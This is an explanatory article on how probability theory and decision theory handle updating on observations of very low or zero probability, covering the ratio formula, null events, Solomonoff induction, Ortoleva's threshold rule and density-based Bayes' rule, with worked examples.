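# Updating and Acting on Observations of Very Low or Zero Probability

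## Probability, evidence and the ratio rule for updating

Probability theory has a standard rule for learning from evidence. Someone who learns that an event B has occurred takes the probability that A and B both occur, divides it by the probability of B, and adopts the result as the new probability of A. The rule works whenever B has a positive probability, however small. If B has probability zero, the rule requires dividing by zero and gives no answer. Such cases are common when there are infinitely many possibilities. For example, a quantity that can take any value in an interval will take some exact value, and nearly every exact value has probability zero. Mathematicians, statisticians, philosophers and game theorists have extended the rule to these cases in several ways, which do not always agree.

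### The basic terms and a first update

The theory starts from a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is the actual one. An event is a set of possibilities, and it occurs when the actual one belongs to it. The usual axioms come from Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English edition of a monograph that first appeared in German in 1933. Every event has a probability of at least 0, the event that contains all the possibilities has probability 1, and if A and B cannot both occur, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. The ratio formula then introduces conditional probability:

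P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

Probability here mostly means an agent's degree of belief, where an agent is anyone who holds beliefs and acts on them. Some authors mean physical chance instead, and probabilities of zero cause the same trouble there too.

A drawer holds nine fair coins and one two-headed coin. An agent picks a coin without looking, tosses it three times and sees three heads. The hypotheses "fair" and "two-headed" form a partition, which is a set of events of which exactly one must occur. The prior of a hypothesis is its probability before the evidence comes in, which is 9/10 for "fair" and 1/10 for "two-headed". The likelihood is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, which is 1/8 for "fair" and 1 for "two-headed". The total probability of the evidence is 9/10 × 1/8 + 1/10 × 1 = 17/80. The posterior of a hypothesis is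 its probability after the evidence, found by multiplying its prior by its likelihood and dividing by this total. For "two-headed", this is (1/10 × 1) / (17/80) = 8/17, or about 0.47. Conditionalisation is the policy of adopting, after learning B, one's earlier probabilities conditional on B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same change in two steps, zeroing and rescaling. The agent sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1. In the example, the probabilities of the surviving possibilities rise from 9/80 and 8/80 to 9/17 and 8/17, and their ratio stays the same. The factor is 1/P(B), so it grows without limit as P(B) approaches zero. If the evidence had probability zero, no possibility with positive probability is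 left to rescale.

Beliefs affect choice through expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a bet costs 3 and pays 10 if the coin is two-headed, and the agent's utility is the money won or lost. Before the tosses, the bet has an expected utility of 1 − 3 = −2. After three heads, it has an expected utility of 80/17 − 3, or about +1.7, so the agent should take the bet.

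If a fourth toss lands tails, the probability of the two-headed hypothesis drops to zero. Under the ratio formula it can never rise again, whatever the later evidence E, because the probability of "two-headed and E" cannot exceed the probability of "two-headed". An agent that conditionalises will therefore come to assign probability zero to some hypotheses, even if it started with no zeros.

### Finite and countable additivity

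Applied repeatedly, the addition axiom covers any finite number of events, so it is called finite additivity. Countable additivity extends the rule to an infinite sequence of events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, no two of which can occur together. Under it, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A set is countable if its members can be put in a list, as the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can. The real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, since every list leaves some out.

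The whole numbers are enough to show the difference between the two rules. If the number 1 has probability 1/2, the number 2 has probability 1/4, the number 3 has probability 1/8, and so on, the probabilities add up to 1 and both rules hold. The first ten numbers already have 1023/1024 of the probability. Easwaran points out in *Conditional Probabilities* that, under countable additivity, there is always some finite set of numbers with at least 99 per cent of the probability, another with at least 99.9 per cent, and so on for any level short of 1.

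A probability assignment is merely finitely additive if it satisfies finite additivity but not countable additivity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* uses the family of sets of whole numbers that are either finite or leave out only finitely many numbers as an example of a domain for finitely additive probability. One assignment gives every finite set probability 0 and every other set in the family probability 1. It is finitely additive because two sets that each leave out only finitely many numbers must overlap, so at most one of any group of non-overlapping sets has probability 1. It is not countably additive because each single number has probability 0 and these zeros add up to 0, but the set of all the numbers has probability 1.

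Whether rational belief must be countably additive is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), Kolmogorov regarded the restriction to countably additive models as arbitrary. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov’s Grundbegriffe*, quotes his remark that "it is almost impossible to elucidate" what countable additivity means in experience. Most mathematicians adopt it anyway because it lets them treat probability as a branch of measure theory, the general theory of length, area and volume.

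### Three things that "very low probability" can mean

An observation may have a small but positive probability. An agent who watches forty tosses of a fair coin always sees a sequence of heads and tails that had a probability of less than one in a trillion. The ratio formula applies here just as it did to three tosses.

A null event is an event that has probability zero but is still possible. If a fair coin is tossed forever, each infinite sequence of results has probability zero, including the one in which every toss lands heads. Hájek (2003) observes in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that if zero probability made this sequence impossible, it would make every sequence impossible, yet one of them does happen. Kolmogorov stated explicitly that probability zero does not imply impossibility. He called a null event practically impossible in a single trial, but added that it might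 still occur in a long enough series of trials.

Vovk shows that this last remark depends on the kind of additivity. Under countable additivity, if an event has probability zero in each trial, the probability that it ever occurs is at most a sum of zeros, even in an infinite series. With finite additivity alone, there is a probability assignment on which the event has probability zero in each trial but probability 1 of occurring in at least one trial. An event's having probability zero therefore doesn't by itself determine how surprising the event should be.

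Finally, the probability may be zero because the agent's hypotheses exclude the observation. For example, an agent certain that its coin is two-headed may see tails, or an agent that allowed only for heads and tails may see the coin land on its edge. Kolmogorov's set of possibilities contains "all the variants which we regard a priori as possible", and an agent can leave out something that can happen. An excluded observation shows that one of the agent's assumptions was false, whereas a null event can occur without the agent having made any mistake, since one of the null events on its list was bound to happen.

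Both situations involve a probability of 0, so they are easy to confuse, and philosophers disagree about how sharply to distinguish them. In one of Hájek's examples, an agent learns that a die has landed odd and so gives "even" probability zero. Hájek holds that the probability of "even" given "even" is still 1. Easwaran rejects the example on the grounds that people use conditional probabilities to update, weigh evidence and choose, and none of these requires conditioning on something they have completely ruled out. Someone who has to take back a belief first gives it up and only then conditions, from the weaker position. How the probability became zero matters a lot, because the agent with the die once took "even" seriously and may have old opinions to fall back on, while the agent that never thought of the coin's edge has none.

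It is also hard to repair the probabilities so that they distinguish possible events of probability zero from impossible events. One proposal, which Thong (2023) traces to de Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran, ranks events by their conditional probabilities and by which events contain others, as well as by their plain probabilities. This places possible events above impossible ones, but Thong gives a counterexample in which it misranks mutually exclusive events with the same positive probability.

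### Why zeros are unavoidable

An agent facing uncountably many mutually exclusive possibilities cannot avoid null events by giving every possibility a positive probability. In any collection of mutually exclusive events, at most n can have a probability above 1/n, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every event with positive probability has a probability above 1/n for some n, so going through these finite groups for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on lists all such events. At most countably many events in the collection can therefore have positive probability. The argument needs only finite additivity.

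An infinitely fine dart that lands somewhere between 0 and 1 could hit any of uncountably many points. If every point gets a precise, real-valued probability, all but countably many of those probabilities must be zero. If the distribution is uniform, so that the probability of an interval equals its length, every point has probability zero. Hájek also gives the example of the exact moment at which a radium atom decays. His general theorem lets an agent avoid these zeros by using infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than every positive real number), or by leaving some probabilities imprecise or unassigned.

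The members of a countable set can all have positive probability, as the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 showed, but not under a uniform distribution over the whole numbers. If each number had the same positive probability p, any collection of more than 1/p numbers would have a total probability above 1. Each number must therefore have probability zero, and the distribution is only finitely additive. De Finetti took this case, a fair lottery over the whole numbers, as a counterexample to countable additivity. Others have taken it as proof that such a lottery makes no sense. DiBella argues in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* that the lottery is no more problematic than a uniform distribution over an interval.

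Easwaran answers the objection that no real agent has uncountably many thoughts by arguing that countably many are enough for an agent to face uncountably many possibilities. Scientists treat every hypothesis of the form "this quantity is greater than p/q", with p and q whole numbers, as meaningful. There are only countably many such hypotheses, but the ways of settling all of them together correspond to the exact values of the quantity, which are uncountable. He also rejects the suggestion that quantum mechanics makes space and time discrete, because the uncertainty relations tie precision in one quantity to spread in another without setting a smallest unit for either. A theory could still be restricted to finite cases, but this would limit the problems it can represent.

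### Where the ratio formula gives no value

If P(B) is zero, then P(A and B) is also zero, since "A and B" cannot be more probable than B. The ratio is then 0/0. The multiplied-out form of the rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(A and B), becomes P(A given B) × 0 = 0, which is true for any value of P(A given B). The unconditional probabilities of A and B therefore do not constrain P(A given B).

Hájek uses the dart to argue that a conditional probability can have a definite value even when the condition has probability zero. Suppose that the dart's distribution is uniform and that it has landed on either 1/4 or 3/4. The probability that it landed on 1/4 is "1/2, surely", he writes. But the event "1/4 or 3/4" has probability zero, so the ratio formula gives no value. There are uncountably many such pairs. Other cases do not need a uniform distribution. Given that the dart hit 1/4, the probability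 that it hit 1/4 is 1, and the probability that an unrelated fair coin lands heads is 1/2.

Hájek treats the ratio formula as an analysis of an existing concept, although many authors call it the definition of conditional probability. If it were only a definition, no example could count against it. He replies that people spoke of the probability of one thing given another long before anyone wrote the formula down, and that the same authors rely on the phrase's ordinary meaning in their accounts of learning and evidence. As an analysis, the formula is inadequate if the concept has a value where the formula has none. He keeps it as a constraint for cases in which P(B) is positive.

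A defender of the formula can argue that intuitions about infinity are unreliable. Most people are surprised that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, and they are right to accept the mathematics. Hájek agrees about the even numbers but denies that the dart case is similar, because a more elaborate construction, also due to Kolmogorov, gives the intuitive value of 1/2 for the dart. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the intuition is confused, but it does less to show that the value depends on the event alone, since the construction works with a whole family of events at once. Myrvold (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, reviews the pitfalls of extending conditional probability to conditions of probability zero and concludes that such probabilities are mostly more trouble than they are worth.

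Statisticians would find it hard to do without probabilities conditional on events of probability zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who is unsure of a coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, and spreads probability uniformly over all values from 0 to 1. The hypothesis that the bias is exactly 0.5 then has probability zero. Given that hypothesis, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5. This is a likelihood, one of the ordinary inputs to Bayesian statistics, and the ratio formula cannot supply it. The problem would remain even if we noted that real instruments report only finitely many digits, because the event with probability zero is the hypothesis and not the observed toss.

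An agent that learns the dart has hit 1/4 or 3/4 can't use the ratio formula to decide what to believe about which point it was. It also has to decide what to do, for instance whether to buy a bet on 1/4 at a given price. Choosing the plan with the greatest expected utility before the throw doesn't settle this. As long as utilities are finite, the utility of whatever happens after a null event is multiplied by zero, so a plan to buy the bet at a ruinous price has the same expected utility as a plan to refuse it.

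## Observations with small but positive probability

As long as the evidence E has a positive probability, the size of P(E) has no effect by itself on how the agent should divide its belief among its hypotheses. To compare two hypotheses H₁ and H₂, divide the posterior of one by the posterior of the other. Both posteriors have P(E) as their denominator, so it cancels:

P(H₁ given E) / P(H₂ given E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E given H₁) / P(E given H₂)].

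E affects the comparison only through the last factor, the likelihood ratio. If the agent also records the results of forty unrelated coin tosses, its total observation becomes about a trillion times less probable under each hypothesis, but the likelihood ratio and the posteriors stay the same.

### The shuffled deck

A deck of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷. After a fair shuffle, each order has probability 1/52!, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁸. Anyone who looks through a shuffled deck sees an order this improbable, and usually has no reason to doubt that the shuffle was fair.

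Suppose an agent gives a prior of 10⁻⁹ to the hypothesis that someone fixed the order of the cards, and the rest to a fair shuffle. How the agent reacts depends on how it divides the 10⁻⁹ among the possible orders. It might spread it evenly over all 52! orders, or put all of it on the order in which decks leave the factory.

| Where the prior of 10⁻⁹ goes | Probability of "fixed" after a random-looking order | Probability of "fixed" after factory order |
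|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all orders | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Factory order only | 0 | 1 minus about 10⁻⁵⁹ |

If the agent spreads its 10⁻⁹ prior for "fixed" evenly over all orders, "fixed" gives each order the same probability as a fair shuffle does. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so no order can change the agent's mind. If it instead puts the whole 10⁻⁹ on factory order, seeing that order gives a likelihood ratio of 52!, which overwhelms the prior.

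Because "fixed" is spread evenly over all orders, its total probability stays the same when the agent sees a particular jumbled order s, but the probabilities within it change greatly. The hypothesis "fixed in order s" rises by a factor of 52!, from about 10⁻⁷⁷ to 10⁻⁹. It ends up no more credible than "fixed" was at the start, because its prior was smaller by the same factor. An agent that thinks of this hypothesis only after seeing the cards should still give it the prior it would have had beforehand, since otherwise every shuffle would look like cheating.

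Any prior on factory order well above 10⁻⁶⁸, not just 10⁻⁹, would lead to near certainty. Whether a very small probability should affect a choice when the stakes are very large is a separate question.

### The universal mixture

An agent can go beyond a few hypotheses and consider every probability distribution that a computer program can calculate. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets it out for an agent that watches a sequence of 0s and 1s. A hypothesis μ gives each finite sequence x a probability μ(x). There are only countably many programs, so the hypotheses form a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. The agent chooses positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, which add up to at most 1, and its own probability for x is the weighted sum

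ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

After the agent sees x, the weight of μᵢ becomes wᵢμᵢ(x) / ξ(x). This is the same calculation as in the drawer of coins, but with an infinite list of hypotheses instead of two. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines Solomonoff's prior with weights wᵢ = 1/2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number i, so hypotheses with shorter descriptions start with more weight.

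No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every hypothesis on the list. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) calls this property universal dominance. For any computable distribution, the mixture gives every finite sequence at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the distribution gives it. One such distribution is a fair coin, which gives every sequence of t bits probability 1/2^t. The mixture therefore gives each of these sequences at least the fair coin's weight divided by 2^t, which is positive. No finite observation has probability zero for this agent, so the ratio formula is always defined.

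Sterkenburg uses the same inequality to limit how much worse the mixture can predict than a hypothesis in it. The log loss of a prediction, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. If a hypothesis has weight 1/1024 in the mixture, the mixture's total log loss never exceeds the hypothesis's by more than 10 bits, however long the sequence.

For the deck, these weights lead to suspicion of roughly the same orders that a sensible person would suspect. A short program can print the factory order, so the hypothesis "fixed in factory order" starts with a fairly large weight. Picking out one order from 52! takes about 226 bits, and most orders have no description much shorter than that. The hypothesis that someone fixed the deck in a particular one of those orders starts with a weight of roughly 1/52! or less, and seeing that order does little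 more than offset the low starting weight.

But which descriptions are short depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal machine. Anyone can design a language in which a very short program prints one particular jumbled order, and an agent that used this language would find that order suspicious. Defenders correctly reply that translating a program into another language adds at most a fixed length, but that length can be enormous. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a poor enough choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg adds that for any sequence, the probabilities under two choices of machine can differ by any factor. The mixture thus replaces the problem of choosing a prior with that of choosing a language, and the theory offers little guidance on that choice.

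Computing the mixture is also a problem. Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin's version avoids part of the difficulty by enlarging the list to include semimeasures. These are like probability distributions, except that the probabilities of "x then 0" and "x then 1" may add up to less than the probability of x, because a program may stop producing output. The mixture then belongs to its own list, and a program can approximate its probabilities from below. But its predictions are ratios of these probabilities, and approximations to the ratios can rise or fall, with no way to tell when they are close.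 Any computable substitute loses the guarantee of learning every computable pattern.

Finally, the data may come from a process that no hypothesis on the list describes. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, as far as he knows, bound by the computability restrictions that bind statisticians. The agent would still give every finite stretch of such data a positive probability, so it could always update, but it might keep predicting badly.

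### Surprise as a sign of a missing hypothesis

An agent with a short list of hypotheses is even more likely to have left out the truth. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, gives the example of an agent who is certain that a coin is fair. After 100 heads in a row, the agent conditionalises and still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. A more cautious agent spreads its prior over all possible biases, and the same run convinces it that the coin nearly always lands heads. But if the results alternate between heads and tails, this agent becomes increasingly confident that the coin is fair, since half of the tosses are heads and the tosses are independent under all its hypotheses. It could add alternation to its list in advance, but there are too many patterns to add them all.

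A Bayesian has difficulty adding a hypothesis later, because the hypotheses already on the list have a total probability of 1, which leaves none for a new one. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, points out that physicists who followed this reasoning would have had to give general relativity probability zero when Einstein introduced it, and no evidence could have raised that probability.

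The philosopher Abner Shimony's answer was to keep some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if none of the listed hypotheses is. But the agent then needs to know how probable the evidence is under the catch-all. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.01 and the evidence has a probability of one in a million under every listed hypothesis. The catch-all's posterior is still 0.01 if the evidence is equally improbable under it, but 0.99 if the evidence has a probability of one in a hundred under it. Nobody knows which of these figures is right, because the catch-all consists of theories that nobody has formulated.

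This difficulty affects *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which averages the verdicts of several views of what makes a system conscious. The paper leaves out an "Unknown Theory X" on the grounds that neither its prior nor its predictions are known. Romanovskiy likewise argues against giving the catch-all a numerical prior or likelihood, and finds no general requirement to include one.

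Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed the idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism, which Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, examine in detail. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all has a prior τ and gives the evidence a probability x(E), but both remain symbols without values. The posterior of a listed hypothesis H is then

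P(H) × P(E given H) / [sum of P(Hᵢ) × P(E given Hᵢ) over the listed hypotheses + τ × x(E)].

The agent cannot calculate a numerical value for this, but it can still compare two listed hypotheses because the unknown terms cancel from the ratio of their probabilities. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent takes that hypothesis's prior out of τ. Sterkenburg and de Heide object that if τ has no definite value, there may be no fact about whether it is large enough to supply the new prior.

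The "silent" version drops τ and makes every probability conditional on the current list. If two hypotheses have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the agent gives a new hypothesis 0.25, the old ones fall to 0.45 and 0.30, so their ratio stays at 3 to 2. This is easy to calculate, and it resembles what statisticians do when they work within a model without asserting that it is true. But the agent no longer assigns a probability to the list containing the true hypothesis.

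Both versions can go wrong if new hypotheses keep arriving. Sterkenburg and de Heide consider an endless stream of false hypotheses, each of which fits all the past data but fails on what comes next. If one arrives at every step and the silent agent always gives it a probability of 1/2, then half of the agent's belief is always in the latest false hypothesis, even when the true one is on the list. Their repair sets a new hypothesis's likelihood on past observations equal to the probability the agent gave them at the time, so the hypothesis gets no credit for fitting old data. It also limits the priors of new hypotheses. With the deck, this would stop "fixed in order s" from gaining support from the order that suggested it. However, a good new theory also gets no credit for explaining what was already known.

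### Ortoleva's threshold rule

Open-minded Bayesianism specifies how an agent should admit a new hypothesis, but not when it should look for one. Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a rule that bases this decision on the size of P(E). The agent has a set of candidate priors, a "prior over priors" ρ that ranks them by plausibility, and a threshold ε. It first adopts the most plausible candidate, π. When it learns E, it keeps π and conditionalises on E if π(E) is above ε. Otherwise, it returns to the full set, multiplies each candidate's plausibility by the probability that candidate gave to E, adopts the candidate with the highest product, and conditionalises that one on E.

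Ortoleva imagines an investor who relies on one economic model until a financial crisis makes her doubt it. The rule is meant partly to describe behaviour, since in experiments people often overreact to news they thought unlikely. As advice, it has two weaknesses, and a small example shows both.

Suppose the investor has a "calm" model with plausibility 0.6 and a "fragile" model with plausibility 0.4, and a threshold of 1 per cent. The calm model gives a 5 per cent probability that a bank will fail this month, and a 30 per cent probability that the market will fall if one does. The fragile model's figures are 10 per cent and 70 per cent. The investor starts with the calm model, and then a bank fails. Since 5 per cent is above the threshold, she keeps the calm model and puts the probability of a market fall at 30 per cent.

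If the same news report also includes the results of ten coin tosses, its probability under the calm model is 0.05/1024, or about 0.00005, so the model fails the test. She compares 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.030 with 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040, both divided by 1024, and switches to the fragile model. Her probability of a market fall is now 0.7, only because the report included ten coin tosses that have nothing to do with banks. An agent that kept both models and conditionalised would arrive at about 0.53 with or without the tosses.

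The probability of any observation falls below a positive threshold if the agent describes the observation in enough detail. Weinstein writes that "it may be certain that some event of probability ε occurs", as with long sequences of coin tosses. Setting a low threshold therefore does not make changes of model rare. The investor has a 5 per cent chance of switching, according to the calm model, even though her threshold is 1 per cent. This does limited damage because failing the test only makes the agent choose again. If no bank fails, the probability of the report with the tosses is again below the threshold, but she keeps the calm model because it wins the comparison. An agent whose only rival to a fair shuffle is "fixed in factory order" will likewise return to the fair shuffle after any jumbled order.

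The second weakness is dynamic inconsistency: the agent's later choices conflict with its earlier plans. Suppose the investor knows that the report will include the tosses. Before it arrives, she sells a bookmaker a ticket for 0.30 that pays 1 if the market falls. The sale is cancelled if no bank fails, and the price is fair under the calm model. If a bank does fail, she switches models and buys an identical ticket for 0.70, so she loses 0.40 whatever the market does. The bookmaker can spread this loss over all outcomes with a side bet that pays her 0.38 if a bank fails and costs her 0.02 if none does, which is also fair when the probability of a bank failure is 5 per cent. She then loses 0.02 in every case. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss.

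### Replies and alternatives

Ortoleva accepts the inconsistency. In place of dynamic consistency he imposes only a condition on cycles of events. For example, if learning A would make the agent sure of B, learning B would make it sure of C, and learning C would make it sure of A, then it must have the same preferences after each of them. He defends using a single model on the grounds that considering every model takes a lot of effort, and that simple theories can predict better because they are less prone to overfitting (fitting accidents in the data). These are reasonable grounds for ignoring some models, but they don't explain why ten coin tosses should bring one back. Weinstein also objects that the requirement rules out very little. When every state is possible, it allows almost any pattern of updating, and ε can be close to 1.

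Weinstein defends occasional non-Bayesian changes of model by proving a limit on the sure loss they allow. The sure loss from a Dutch book cannot exceed the agent's initial probability of ever making such a change, multiplied by the most it stands to win or lose on bets made afterwards. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of ever changing models, and can win or lose at most $100 afterwards, its sure loss is at most $5. For the investor the limit is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, and she lost 0.02.

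The agent therefore has to control the total probability of a change, however probable or improbable the observation that triggers it. Weinstein shows how to do this without planning for every possible history. When the agent begins to suspect a pattern, it names the future observations that would make it give up its model and notes their total probability at that moment. If these totals add up to at most 5 per cent along every possible course of events, the overall probability of a change is also at most 5 per cent. For example, an agent that names factory order before the cards appear may reject the fair shuffle if it sees that order, but it may not reject the shuffle after seeing a jumbled order just because that order was improbable.

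Another way to avoid the problem of fine descriptions is to compare models by their likelihood ratio. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021), the agent switches only when the data are sufficiently more probable under a rival model than under its current one. The fragile model makes a bank failure twice as probable as the calm model does, and including the coin tosses doesn't change this ratio. But a likelihood ratio doesn't reflect how plausible the rival was to begin with. Whenever order s appears, it is 52! times as probable under "fixed in order s" as under a fair shuffle, so an agent that considers enough rivals will always find one that fits better. Ba finds that if there is no limit on the number of rivals, overfitting can lead the agent to abandon even the true model. An agent can also keep a false model if its own actions prevent it from seeing contrary evidence.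 Very pessimistic investors, for example, stay out of the market and never learn that they are wrong.

These objections count against using the size of P(E) as the signal to depart from Bayes' rule. They don't show that an agent whose list of hypotheses omits the truth should keep using the rule. The usual argument for conditionalisation assumes that the truth is on the list, and *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) shows that other ways of updating can do better when it is not.

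When the threshold ε is zero, an agent following Ortoleva's rule conditionalises on any observation to which it gave a positive probability, however small, and chooses a new prior only when the observation had probability zero. Ortoleva proves that his rule satisfies dynamic consistency only when ε is zero. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) treats a similar case, in which an agent sees something that none of the causal models it believes possible could produce. The paper's example is a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras and ends up with more cobras because people start breeding them. The agent in the paper has further beliefs to fall back on, though it need not be aware of them beforehand.

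Ortoleva's rule still leaves the choice of the new prior largely to the agent. In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) prove that following the rule amounts to moving to the belief closest to the old one among those that fit the evidence. But the agent decides what counts as close, so two agents with the same prior can react quite differently to the same zero-probability observation.

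## Updating with probability densities

An agent that measures a length or a waiting time and treats the reading as exact observes something of probability zero every time. Statisticians update on such readings with a form of Bayes' rule in which probability densities replace probabilities, so they don't pick a new prior each time. This rule gives definite and sensible answers for most data, but it goes wrong in some simple cases.

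### Densities and the rule

A density describes how thickly probability is spread along a line. If a quantity Y has density f, the probability that Y falls between a and b is the area under f between those points. For a short interval of width w around y, that probability is roughly f(y) × w. A density can be greater than 1, and it has units. If Y is a length in metres, its density is measured in probability per metre, and the same density expressed per centimetre is 100 times smaller.

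For an unknown quantity θ and an observed value y, the density form of Bayes' rule is

f(θ given y) = f(θ) × f(y given θ) / f(y).

The prior density is f(θ), the likelihood is f(y given θ), and f(y) is the integral of their product over all values of θ. All three can be positive even though the event "Y = y" has probability zero. When θ is continuous, the ratio formula cannot give the likelihood, so the modeller specifies it directly.

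Some terms in Bayes' theorem can be probabilities while others are densities. For example, an agent that spreads its belief uniformly over a coin's bias has a prior density of 1 at every bias θ between 0 and 1. The probability of heads given θ is θ, and the total probability of heads is 1/2. After one head, the density at θ is therefore θ / (1/2) = 2θ.

Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, work through a case in which both quantities are continuous. Suppose that buses arrive at an unknown rate of θ per minute. The prior is a Gamma(2,2) distribution, which has density 4θe^(−2θ) and a mean of 1 bus per minute. Given θ, the waiting time Y has an exponential distribution, with density θe^(−θy). The product of the two is 4θ²e^(−(2+y)θ), and integrating this over θ gives f(y) = 8/(2+y)³. Dividing the product by f(y) gives the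 posterior:

f(θ given y) = [(2+y)³ / 2] × θ²e^(−(2+y)θ).

This is a Gamma(3, 2+y) distribution with mean 3/(2+y). After a 4-minute wait, the mean rate falls from 1 to 0.5 buses per minute, and the probability that the rate is below 0.5 rises from 0.26 to 0.58.

### The link with ordinary conditioning

If the agent learns only that the wait was between 3 and 5 minutes, its evidence has a probability of about 0.08, so the ratio formula applies and gives a mean rate of 0.519. If it learns instead that the wait was between 3.9 and 4.1 minutes, the mean rate is 0.5002. As the interval around 4 minutes shrinks, the mean approaches 0.5, the same value the density rule gives.

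The same happens for any probability about θ. Let δ be half the width of the interval. The probability that θ is at most t and Y lies within δ of y is about 2δ times the integral of the joint density at y over θ up to t. The probability that Y lies within δ of y is about 2δ × f(y). The ratio formula divides the first probability by the second, so 2δ cancels, leaving the density rule.

The argument requires f(y) to be positive, and both f(y) and the integral of the joint density up to t to be continuous in y. Under these conditions, the interval does not have to be centred on y. Yan and colleagues note that intervals from y − δ to y + 2δ lead to the same limit, and that changing the scale used to measure Y only changes how fast the interval closes in from each side.

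If a density is discontinuous at the observed value, the limiting posterior can depend on where the shrinking intervals lie relative to that value. Suppose Y is uniform between 0 and 1 under one hypothesis and between 0 and 2 under a rival, with equal prior probabilities. The agent sees Y = 1, where the first density drops from 1 to 0. The first hypothesis's posterior is 1/2 for intervals centred on 1, 2/3 for intervals that end at 1, and 0 for intervals that start just above 1.

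Real instruments round their readings, so a reading of "4.0 minutes" stands for an interval of positive probability. The agent could condition on this interval with the ratio formula. The density rule is a convenient approximation to that calculation, and it is accurate as long as the densities hardly change across the interval.

### Versions of a density

Probabilities depend only on the areas under a density. Changing the standard normal density to 0 at the single point 42 would leave the probability of every interval the same. Densities that differ without affecting any probabilities are called versions of one another.

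Posteriors have versions too. Yan and colleagues alter the waiting-time rule only at y = 42, replacing the Gamma(3, 44) posterior with the density e^(−θ). An agent that waited exactly 42 minutes would then expect 1 bus per minute instead of about 0.07. Yet the altered rule agrees with the prior and the likelihood as well as the usual one, since every event involving θ and Y keeps the same probability. The rule could be changed in the same way at any other value of y, or at every value in a set of probability zero. Strictly speaking, the agent's probabilities therefore do not determine its posterior at the value it observes.

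Yan and colleagues call the altered rule "somewhat daft" and reply that there is no chance of Y taking a value at which the two rules disagree. This is reassuring before the observation but less so afterwards, because whichever value the agent saw had probability zero, and the same reply could be used to defend a strange posterior at that value. A better reason for choosing the usual rule is that it is the only version that varies continuously with y, and so the only one that always matches conditioning on narrow intervals. Continuity does not follow from the axioms of probability, but an agent whose readings are rounded has good reason to require it.

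The usual formula can also fail at a single value. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) gives an example in which a quantity Z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown variance, and the prior puts a lot of probability on variances very close to 0. At Z = 0, the total f(0) in the denominator is infinite, so the formula gives no posterior. In theory Z has no chance of being exactly 0, but a programmer may well enter 0 as the observed value, and an instrument that rounds will sometimes give a reading of 0.

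### Observing a function of the unknown quantity

Density-based updating needs a joint density for the unknown quantity and the observation, which doesn't exist if the observation is an exact function of the unknown quantity. If Z = X², for example, every possible pair (X, Z) lies on a curve, and the pair has no joint density because a curve has zero area.

Saad's main example is a program in which X has a standard normal distribution and the user observes that X² = 4. X must be 2 or −2, and by symmetry each should have probability 1/2. Someone who habitually uses probabilities for discrete quantities and densities for continuous ones would divide the density of X at 2 (about 0.054) by the density of X² at 4 (about 0.027). This gives 2 a "probability" of 2, and the same calculation for −2 brings the total to 4.

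The error comes from comparing densities on different scales. When X² lies within 0.01 of 4 and X is positive, X lies in an interval around 2 that is about a quarter as wide, because x² changes 2x = 4 times as fast as x at x = 2. The density of X must therefore be multiplied by 1/4 before it is compared with the density of X², which gives the correct 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 for each value.

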